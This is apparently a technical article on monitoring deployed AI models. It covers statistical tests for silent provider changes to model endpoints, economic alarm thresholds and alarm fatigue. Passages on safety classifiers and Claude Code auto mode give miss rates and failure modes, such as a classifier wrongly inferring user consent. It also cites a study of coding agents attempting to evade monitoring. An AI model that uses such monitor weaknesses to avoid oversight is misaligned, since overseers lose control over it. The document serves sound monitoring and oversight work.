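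When a product runs for months, the team can't collect hundreds of complete histories of normal operation, and a small lasting change only becomes visible as evidence accumulates. If the measure is a simple count with a well-understood baseline, a CUSUM is enough. An e-detector takes longer to detect a change, but the delay is justified when the team can bound normal behaviour and can't describe it in full. Adaptive bets make sense when the team also doesn't know what kind of change to expect.

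The threshold that Schirmer and colleagues calibrate is reliable only while new conversations resemble the labelled examples. It also applies to each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the model itself has changed. A team can detect a lasting change in the model by counting the conversations that raise an alarm each day and feeding that count into a CUSUM or an e-detector, while still using the threshold to stop individual replies early.

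## Testing whether a provider has changed the model

A company that builds a product on another firm's model usually can't inspect the weights or the servers, so it can only send probes and study the replies. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 doesn't guarantee that the model is fixed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the configuration behind the name may differ from the one a customer evaluated a month earlier, even if the provider considers the model to be the same. Because replies vary even when the model hasn't changed, the customer needs a two-sample test, which assesses whether the replies from before and after some date could have come from the same probability distribution.

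### From benchmarks to two-sample tests

The obvious way to look for a change is to run the same benchmark twice. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version called almost every number composite, so it scored about 50% without doing the arithmetic. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

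OpenAI offered these openly as different versions, so the study measured a known change, not a hidden one. Benchmarks also reveal only changes that affect their scores, and they are expensive to repeat. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole replies. Its test sends the same 25 or so prompts to two endpoints, or to one endpoint at two times, and collects about ten replies to each. It then takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If nothing has changed, an old reply and a new one should agree, on average, as much as two old replies or two new ones. The test statistic is the average agreement among old replies, plus that among new replies, minus twice the average agreement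 between old and new. If those averages were 6, 7 and 5 matching tokens, the statistic would be 6 + 7 − 2 × 5 = 3.

In simulations the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included watermarking and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

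*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), however, checked the test independently and found that its power against 8-bit quantisation of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would reject an unchanged model. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the distributions of simple text measures such as sentiment and vocabulary, but it used 2,000 fictional reviews from each of the OpenAI models it studied. Recent methods are cheaper and more sensitive, and most need far less text.

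### Logprob tracking

Logprobs carry more information than sampled replies. The method that Chauvin and colleagues call logprob tracking uses them as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the logprobs that the provider returns, typically for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat this to get N replies from before the suspected change and N from after it. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
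3. Average each token's logprob over the old replies, and separately over the new ones.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
5. Shuffle all 2N replies into two random groups of N and recalculate S, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 before and −0.55, −1.10 and −3.30 after. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and their mean, S, is 0.15. If only 2 of 1,000 shuffles give an S at least that large, the p-value is 0.002. Shuffling shows how much S varies by chance, so the user doesn't need a formula for the noise that other requests in a batch add to the logprobs.

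A prompt as short as the letter "x" can reveal a change in how a model writes code or answers medical questions, because fine-tuning and quantisation alter weights that the model uses for every prompt. Gao and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning a model on code for 42 steps detectably changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. In the logprob study, prompts of up to 33 tokens did only about one percentage point better than "x". This reasoning does not apply to changes outside the model. A new filter that blocks questions about weapons, for example, would not affect the reply to "x".

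To measure sensitivity, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It produces 58 altered versions of a model using fine-tuning, added noise and pruning, which deletes some of the weights. The alterations range from a single step of fine-tuning to severe damage. The table shows results for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The AUC is the chance that a test on an altered model gives a higher statistic than a test on the unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

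| Method | AUC | Cost per year | Smallest share of weights deleted that it detects well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 | 1/1,024 or less |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 | $332 | 1/16 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 | 1/2 |

The 95% intervals for the first two AUCs overlap widely (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the overall scores don't prove that logprob tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions. Its advantages are its lower price and greater sensitivity to small changes. The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so a test that compares ten replies with ten others uses 20 hours of data. Collecting ten fresh replies every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

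All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. At the very low learning rate used in TinyChange, one step of LoRA changed a small model about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Many of these changes may therefore be too small to matter to users.

A monitor can also have a high AUC and still be unusable. The AUC averages performance over all possible thresholds, but only the strictest are practical for a monitor that runs every hour, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every four days.

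### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The survey that found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in just over four months used logprob tracking. No provider confirmed a change and no endpoint was known to be stable, so the researchers couldn't measure a false-alarm rate and chose a very cautious rule. Every hour they calculated S from two neighbouring windows of 24 hourly replies. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running average.

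The threshold of twelve standard deviations is far stricter than the three used in a Shewhart chart, but a strict threshold was needed to limit false alarms. The survey covered 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hours, so an hourly test at the usual 5% level would have produced nearly 19,000 of them. Some endpoints' logprobs also varied much more than others'. Comparing 24-hour windows also helps prevent false alarms, because a regular daily cycle in server load affects both windows equally.

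The other condition is also demanding, because an S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens typically became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The survey therefore counted only shifts much larger than the smallest ones in TinyChange, and it probably missed some real changes. It may also have counted trivial ones. At one endpoint, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

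Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Customers might expect these models to be the most stable. About 150 of the 189 endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models, which partly explains the high proportion. But those companies' endpoints also changed more often, about 1.1 times a year on average, compared with 0.27 for the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. Two of the 37 changes also appeared on paid versions of the same free endpoints, so the count includes some events twice.

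| Provider | Endpoint-years observed | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0.0 |
| All ten providers | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 |

The survey found no large changes in OpenAI's endpoints, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the models never change. If the endpoints had one large change every three years on average, a survey of this length would still find none about one time in ten.

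The main limitation of logprob tracking is access to logprobs. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. Providers can also stop returning them or make them more expensive to get. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI set a minimum of 16 output tokens for requests to GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, although its own interface still accepted requests for one token.

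### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get similar sensitivity from the output tokens alone, using border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely.

If the logits of the two leading tokens differ by g, the first has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)), where T is the temperature. A low temperature magnifies this difference. The table shows the effect of an update that increases g by 0.01.

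| Temperature | Leading token's probability, starting from a tie | Leading token's probability, starting from a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.2% | 73.1% to 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% to 52.5% | 99.995% to 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 73.1% | 100% to 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% to 99.995% | 100% to 100% |

At a temperature of 0.001, the tiny update makes one of two previously equally likely outputs almost certain. For an ordinary prompt, lowering the temperature hides the update instead.

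The paper proves a general version of this result. With two tokens, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of each reply is p(1 − p)(δ/T)², where δ is the change in the gap. When the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as T falls. When they are not tied, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e^(−g/T), which outweighs the growth of 1/T², so the ratio goes to zero.

Exact ties are common in practice, although logits can take so many values that ties should almost never occur. The researchers attribute this to rounding and to the effects of other requests in the batch. To find inputs that produce ties, called border inputs, a user sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most endpoints. The researchers found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints,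 depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for reasoning tokens.

The user then samples each border input 50 times and records the tokens produced. Later, the user samples it again and compares the two sets of tokens. In its strict form, the test reports a change if any token appears in only one of the sets. This is the support-mismatch test, where the support is the set of tokens the model can produce.

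The paper's theorems give limits on both kinds of error. Suppose k tokens are tied, each equally likely, and the user takes n₁ reference replies and n₂ new ones. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

If the update breaks the tie so that only one of the tokens remains, the probability of missing it is at most (1/k)^n₁.

With two tied tokens, 50 reference replies and 3 new ones, the chance of a miss is at most (1/2)^50, which is less than one in a quadrillion. But the chance of a false alarm is 2 × (1/2)^50 + 2 × (1/2)^3, or about 25%, since three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in four. Taking eight new replies would lower the false alarm rate to 0.8%, and taking 15 would lower it to about 0.006%, or roughly one false alarm every two years of hourly testing.

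Ties are also rarely perfect. If one token comes up 90% of the time, three replies agree by chance 73% of the time. The experiments therefore used a version of the test that better tolerates imperfect ties. It takes three replies to each of five border inputs and measures how far the new token frequencies are from the reference frequencies. For five perfect two-way ties, this distance averages about 0.25 while the model is unchanged and about 0.5 after an update breaks all of them.

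On TinyChange, which now had nine models, this version reached an AUC of 0.9 at about $2.20 a year. Model equality testing needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, even at temperature zero, where it works better than at its original setting. The $2.20 pays for a complete test of 15 requests every hour, while the 14 cents for logprob tracking pays for one request an hour, so this version costs about the same per request as logprob tracking.

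In a field trial, the researchers tested 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 changes. They counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. This rule excludes brief faults, but it means a change can't be confirmed until four days after it happens. One of the eight has a confirmed cause. The hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model on January 29, 2026, according to its public changelog. Two more changes may be related to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model.

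Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob survey. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the endpoints and rules were different. Eight events are also too few for a precise estimate, as they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one to almost five a year.

### Using the same prompts for every endpoint

A border input for one model is usually not one for another, so after a change the user may have to search for new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a fixed set of prompts. Every few hours, its system collects 800 short replies from an endpoint, converts them to embeddings and uses shuffling, as in logprob tracking, to compare them with a baseline. It then uses e-values, the betting-based measures behind the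 e-detector, to combine evidence from successive comparisons.

Each of the tests above controls the chance of error in a single comparison, so a monitor that repeats them needs some method of this kind. Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM charts as an alternative to explore for logprob tracking. A weakness of Leshin and colleagues' approach is that every comparison uses the same baseline. If the baseline replies happened to be unusual, all the later comparisons would look suspicious.

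In controlled trials, the system detected changes of model family, version, serving software and quantisation at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, accumulating evidence across them because no single check was convincing.

### Tests against a trusted copy

Comparing an endpoint's outputs with its own earlier outputs can't reveal a substitution that took place before monitoring began. To detect that, the user needs a trusted version of the model for comparison.

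Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, run an authentic copy of the model on their own hardware. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, they take one reply from the provider and 100 from the copy. They score each reply by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens its tokens tend to fall, then find where the provider's reply ranks among the copy's. If the two models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly. If the provider has substituted a cheaper model, its replies may be unusual too often, which makes the ranks bunch together. They use a standard test, the Cramér–von Mises test, to measure how far the ranks are from an even spread.

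The researchers simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to an altered model, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 39% to 64% for models quantised to 4 bits, higher than for model equality testing in all three cases. For 8-bit versions it was only 5% to 13%, and no other method did much better. Hidden instructions to ignore the model's safety rules were much easier to detect, at 86% to 90%. The test also detected LoRA fine-tuning within one pass through 500 examples, at a learning rate 100 times that of TinyChange.

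Tests that need a local copy of the model can't be used on proprietary models such as GPT and Claude. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that uses the model's official endpoint as the reference instead. The test is for relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models and could profit by secretly serving cheaper ones.

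The test asks five simple multiple-choice questions, such as a request to pick a random number from a list, because models differ in their favourite answers. The auditor sends each question to the relay 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers from the official endpoint, using a chi-squared test. This produces five p-values. The Cauchy combination test merges them by averaging

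tan(π(0.5 − p))

over the five questions and converting the average back into a single p-value. The formula gives enormous weight to very small p-values. For example, if one question gives 0.001 and the others give 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined p-value is about 0.005. A substitution that shows up in only one question can therefore still be detected.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 recent models. In a closer look at four of the claimed models, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. The false alarm rate could still be much higher than the overall error rate, because 15 of every 16 cases were substitutions. A test that caught every substitution could be 99.5% accurate and still wrongly accuse 8% of honest relays.

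The test can also suggest which model a relay is using, by finding the stored set of answers that best matches the relay's. In simulations, it identified the substitute 98% of the time with just five answers per question. This works only if the auditor has already sampled the substitute model.

| Test | What the user needs | Requests per test |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Earlier replies or a trusted copy | About 250, of 50 tokens or more |
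| Logprob tracking | Access to logprobs | 10 in TinyChange, 24 in the survey |
| Border inputs | Prompts with near-tied answers | 15 |
| Fixed prompts with embeddings | Earlier replies | 800, of a few tokens |
| Rank-based test | The model's weights and hardware to run them | 100 |
| Relay test | A trusted official endpoint | 250 |

### Changes that may be harmless

All of these tests look for any difference between two distributions, and many differences don't matter to users. When the system built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a model hosted by Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The system had detected a real change, but the model's weights may well have been the same.

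Some endpoints may never be stable enough to monitor in this way. In November 2025, the same system flagged a change at nearly every check of the Kimi K2 model hosted by DeepInfra, but flagged none at Moonshot, which developed the model. A host that spreads requests over several kinds of machine could cause such frequent flags without updating anything.

Formatting can have the same effect. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, model equality testing flagged one provider's Mistral model every time. The provider omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%. Miao and colleagues also found that adding a neutral system prompt or slightly changing the temperature often made an honest relay fail their test.

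A less sensitive test raises fewer such alarms. The rank-based test flagged a switch between types of NVIDIA GPU only 6% to 9% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance. But it missed most 8-bit quantisation, which a customer might well want to know about. There is no evidence yet that any of these tests can avoid flagging harmless changes while detecting harmful ones of the same size.

The size of a change is only a rough guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a set of programming problems, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Changes can also matter for reasons other than accuracy. A small update that makes a model more willing to help with dangerous requests could matter more than a large one that changes its style.

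Chauvin and colleagues accept that logprob tracking can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. But they argue that providers should disclose any systematic change in the outputs, whatever the cause, because it can affect research and products. They also see the test as a cheap first step and say an alarm should lead to a more thorough investigation.

The first part of this reply is convincing for researchers who need to reproduce a result, since hardware alone can change a benchmark score. It is also partly convincing on safety grounds, because infrastructure faults degraded Claude's replies for weeks in 2025. But customers who care only about harmful behaviour will find many of these alarms distracting, even when they are technically correct.

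For them, the second part matters more, and its strength depends on how often alarms occur. At the survey's average of 0.86 a year for each endpoint, a team that relies on ten endpoints would have about nine investigations a year, which is manageable. At DeepInfra's rate, the team would have several a day and would soon ignore them. It could raise the threshold or compare the endpoint's usual range of behaviour over several days, but it would then miss smaller changes.

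The investigation also needs preparation, because customers can no longer sample a model once the provider has replaced it. To learn whether an update has changed refusals, accuracy or tool use, a team needs a recent set of replies to probes on those subjects from before the update. It can collect these replies much less often than it sends the letter "x", perhaps once a week, and then repeat the probes as soon as the single-letter test raises an alarm.

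## Setting the alarm threshold by the cost of errors

The best threshold for an alarm depends on how common the problem is and how serious false alarms and late detections are. A conventional three-sigma limit takes no account of either. It is the same for a chart of spelling mistakes as for a chart of leaked passwords, although a week's delay in detecting a change matters much more for the passwords.

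### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

Suppose 10 of a product's 1,000,000 daily conversations are harmful. A judge catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so it raises 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct, even though the judge is right about 99.9% of all conversations.

Bayes' rule gives this share directly. If π is the base rate (the share of conversations that are harmful), s is the judge's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate, then

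P(harmful, given a flag) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Here that is 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.001), or 0.9%. The rule is easier to use with odds, because a flag multiplies the odds of harm by s / f, which is 900 for this judge. The odds are about 1 to 100,000 before the flag and 9 to 1,000 after it.

Most of the same judge's flags would be correct if the problem were common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. At that base rate, 95% of the judge's flags would be correct.

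If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, 1,009 alarms a day take 84 hours to review. At $5 an alarm, the team pays about $560 for every harmful conversation it finds, so the reviews are worthwhile only if finding one is worth more than that.

These sums depend on the false-positive rate, and low rates are hard to measure. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that block requests for help with dangerous weapons. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. If a judge flags none of n harmless conversations, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A team therefore needs about 3,000 harmless conversations without a single flag to show the rate is below 0.1%, and about 300,000 to show it is below 0.001%.

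### Adding another stage of review

Suppose a second judge with the same error rates checks every flag, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It upholds 8.1 of the 9 correct flags and 1 of the 1,000 false ones, so about 89% of the remaining alarms are real. The second flag multiplies the odds that an alarm is real, previously 9 to 1,000, by another factor of 900. But the two stages together catch only 81% of harmful conversations, down from 90%.

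In practice the two judges' mistakes are usually related. Both may wrongly flag a scene from a crime novel in which someone mixes a poison, for example. If the second judge upholds 20% of the false flags instead of 0.1%, about 208 alarms remain and only 4% of them are real.

Even people and classifiers tend to miss the same things. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which normally asks its user to approve risky actions. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among a series of ordinary permission requests. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, while the classifier blocked 937. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%) and 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). If the testers' errors had been independent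 of the classifier's, these two percentages would have been about the same.

Two stages are likely to be even more alike if they run the same model on the same text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no verdict on each action. If the filter flags an action, the same model rereads the text and reasons before giving its own verdict. The second stage cut false positives on 10,000 real actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. There were only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A third reading of the same text would probably repeat that mistake.

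Detectors that use different evidence should be closer to independent. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, one detector uses the conversation and another uses the model's internal activity, and each appears to catch things the other misses.

### Alarms on conversations and alarms on rates

An alarm on a changed rate, such as one from a CUSUM of daily flags, has a much higher base rate than an alarm on a single conversation. The logprob survey found 0.86 suspected changes a year per endpoint. If a chart detects changes at that rate and has an ARL0 of 290 days, it will give about 1.3 false alarms a year, so roughly 40% of its alarms will be real, compared with 0.9% for single-conversation alarms. This doesn't require an exceptionally accurate judge.

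The consequences of errors differ too. A false alarm about one conversation wastes a few minutes, and a miss leaves one harmful conversation undiscovered. A false alarm about a rate can occupy several engineers for days, and a missed change in the rate keeps causing harm until somebody notices it.

A team usually needs both kinds of alarm. The 1,000 false flags a day are part of a rate chart's baseline, but their random variation could hide a doubling of the 10 harmful conversations for weeks. Reviewing single flags would find some of those conversations on the first day.

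### What a threshold costs

The statistician Acheson Duncan introduced the economic design of control charts in 1956. He expressed the cost of running a process as a function of the chart's settings and looked for the settings that minimized it. In *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts*, Goel, Jain and Wu (1968) showed how to find the exact optimum for three of these settings: the sample size, the width of the limits and the time between samples.

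For a deployed model, a simple version of the expected cost per day is

cost ≈ c / ARL0 + r × (c + H × d)

where c is the cost of an investigation, r is the average number of real changes per day, d is the detection delay in days and H is the harm per day of delay. The first term is the cost of false alarms. The formula assumes that real changes are rare and that an investigation of a real change always finds it. It also treats every investigation as equally expensive. The cost of investigating real changes, r × c, is the same for every threshold, so it doesn't affect the choice.

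Suppose that once a year the product's flags rise from 10 to 13 a day, every flag represents a harmful conversation, and an investigation costs $5,000. Each day of delay in detecting the rise then means three extra harmful conversations. The team is choosing between two CUSUM thresholds.

| Yearly cost | Lower threshold (ARL0 290 days, delay 9 days) | Higher threshold (ARL0 2,900 days, delay 14 days) |
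|---|---|---|
| False alarms | $6,300 | $600 |
| Harm at $200 per conversation | $5,400 | $8,400 |
| **Total at $200** | **$11,700** | **$9,000** |
| Harm at $2,000 per conversation | $54,000 | $84,000 |
| **Total at $2,000** | **$60,300** | **$84,600** |

The higher threshold is cheaper if harm costs $200 per conversation, or $600 per day of delay, while the lower one is cheaper at $2,000 per conversation. The two break even at about $380 per conversation, so a team that can't price the harm exactly only has to decide whether it costs more or less than that.

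The team can also calculate the best ARL0. The delay is roughly log(ARL0) / D, where D is the average evidence per day after the change, so the cost is lowest when

ARL0 ≈ c × D / (r × H)

In the example, D is 0.41, which gives about 1,250 days between false alarms at $200 per conversation and 125 days at $2,000. If harm costs ten times as much, the team should accept ten times as many false alarms.

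The estimates don't have to be precise. At $200 per conversation, doubling the ARL0 from its best value raises the total cost by about 2%, and halving it raises the cost by about 6%, though an error of a factor of ten is more serious.

Duncan's approach also applies to the number of conversations the team scores. If the judge costs one cent per conversation, scoring only half of the 2,000 daily conversations would save $3,650 a year. But at an ARL0 of 290 days, it would lengthen the delay from about 9 days to between 14 and 15. The extra harm would cost about $3,500 at $200 per conversation, which cancels nearly all the saving, and about $35,000 at $2,000 per conversation.

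Factories use more detailed models. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) applies Lorenzen and Vance's widely used 1986 model and includes the costs of sampling and repair. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) argues that the Lorenzen–Vance formula is wrong for charts that, like the CUSUM, carry information forward from earlier samples. The simple formula above also leaves out how high the sum already is when a change begins, but the resulting error is small compared with the uncertainty about harm.

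### Many charts at once

A team that tracks ten measures for each of 20 groups of users has 200 charts. If the charts are independent and have two-sided limits at 3 standard deviations, each has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm each day, so the team gets about one every two days. To get one a month across all the charts, each chart needs an average of 200 × 30, or 6,000, days between false alarms (its ARL0). For normally distributed data, this means widening the limits from 3 to 3.76 standard deviations.

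This is a Bonferroni-style correction, which divides the permitted number of false alarms among the charts. It works even when the charts are correlated, because the expected numbers of false alarms still add up. For the CUSUM in the example, raising the ARL0 from 290 to 6,000 days lengthens the delay from 9 days to about 15. The shares don't have to be equal, so the team can allow more false alarms on the charts that track the worst harms.

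False-discovery control limits the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to do this, and a team could apply it every day:

1. For each chart, calculate a p-value, which is the chance that an unchanged chart would be at least as far from its centre line as this one is today.
2. Sort the 200 p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than q × k / 200, where q is the permitted share of false alarms.
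4. Raise an alarm on the k charts with the smallest p-values.

The requirement becomes easier to meet when many charts move together, as they might after a model update.

The team could also pool the charts by adding up their standardised scores and charting the total. The table shows how many standard deviations from normal the affected charts must be to cause an alarm, if each method gives about one false alarm a month and the other charts are exactly at their averages.

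| Charts affected | Bonferroni-style limits | False-discovery control | Pooled chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 30 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.15 |

A pooled chart is excellent at detecting a small change that affects everything, but nearly useless for detecting a change in one group. Its advantage also depends on the individual charts being independent. If all 200 charts shift by 0.3 standard deviations, the total shifts by 4.2 of its own standard deviations when the charts are independent, but by only 0.9 when each pair has a correlation of 0.1. Charts that share a judge and the same users could easily be that correlated.

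The table makes Bonferroni-style limits look worse than they are because it ignores random variation. If every chart shifted by two standard deviations, random variation would push about eight of them over the 3.76 limit on the first day, triggering an alarm. False-discovery control would flag about 50, which better shows how widespread the change is.

Controlling false discoveries over time is harder. Until something changes, every alarm is false, so a single alarm makes the share of false alarms 100%. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that limiting the false share among all detections so far is stricter than setting an ARL0. The threshold rises as monitoring continues, so a late change can take a long time to detect. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes a measure called error over patience, which divides the expected error by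 the time spent monitoring. Like an ARL0, it lets false alarms accumulate at a limited rate.

Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, control the share of alarms that are false separately at each point in time. They let each CUSUM keep running after an alarm, and they cap the sum so that it can fall again soon after the process returns to normal. This suits a dashboard that shows which charts are abnormal now.

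All of these methods need accurate false-alarm rates for the individual charts. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested shift detectors on the outputs of four safety classifiers. The detectors raised an alarm in 91.5% of the cases with a real shift and in 5.6% of 800 unchanged streams. But the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across classifiers, so a team can't assume a setting that works for one chart will work for all.

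In the cost formula, the best threshold for each chart doesn't depend on how many other charts there are. The number of charts still matters in practice, because a team has limited time and people respond less carefully when most alarms are false.

### Evidence on alarm fatigue

Hospitals have studied this problem for decades. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that intensive-care nurses face an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and that studies have found 86% to 99.5% of patient-monitor alarms to be false. Establishing such figures takes careful labelling. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored all the monitor data from 461 intensive-care patients and had nurse scientists check 12,671 arrhythmia alarms.

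*Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a US survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff in 2005 and 2006. Nuisance alarms were frequent according to 81% of them, and 78% said these alarms reduced trust and led clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, an observational study in Rio de Janeiro, recorded 227 alarms, but only 10 were for abnormal heart rhythms because most alarms of that kind were not enabled. A log with few alarms can therefore mean that nobody is checking. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration.

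In the experiment with Claude Code, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's performance didn't change with the length of the session. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was testing a product that replaces human approval, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But users approve 97% of approval requests in ordinary use, which suggests that many no longer read them closely.

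Alarm fatigue can reverse the result of the cost calculation. If a team using the lower threshold wrongly dismisses half of its real alarms and restarts the CUSUM each time, it needs two alarms on average to recognise a change. Its delay doubles from 9 days to 18, which is longer than the 14 days at the higher threshold. If having fewer alarms at the higher threshold lets the team investigate them all properly, that threshold is better however severe the harm.

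### What AI developers have published

Developers have published few false-alarm rates for changes in a model's overall behaviour. Most of the rates they have published are for single conversations or actions. The table includes *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), in which the evaluation group METR tested monitors on records of agents' work.

| Monitor | False-positive or refusal rate | Per million items |
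|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, fast filter alone | 8.5% of actions | 85,000 |
| Claude Code auto mode, both stages | 0.4% of actions | 4,000 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 version | 0.38% of conversations | 3,800 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 version | 0.05% of conversations | 500 |
| METR's tests | 5% of agent runs, fixed in advance | 50,000 |

Even the lowest of these rates would produce 500 false alarms for every 9 correct ones in the opening example. METR's 5% rate is useful for comparing monitors but much too high for production. METR presumed 8,229 runs harmless without manual review and expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so those runs alone can't show whether a monitor's false-positive rate is as low as 0.1%.

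Developers keep false alarms manageable by limiting the disruption caused by the first response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the first stage passed about 10% of traffic to a classifier that needed more computing power. Escalating that much traffic only added computation, whereas refusing it would have been intolerable. Similarly, when Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. Limiting the disruption from each block matters because even a 0.4% false-positive rate gives a session with 100 checked actions a 33% chance of at least one false block.

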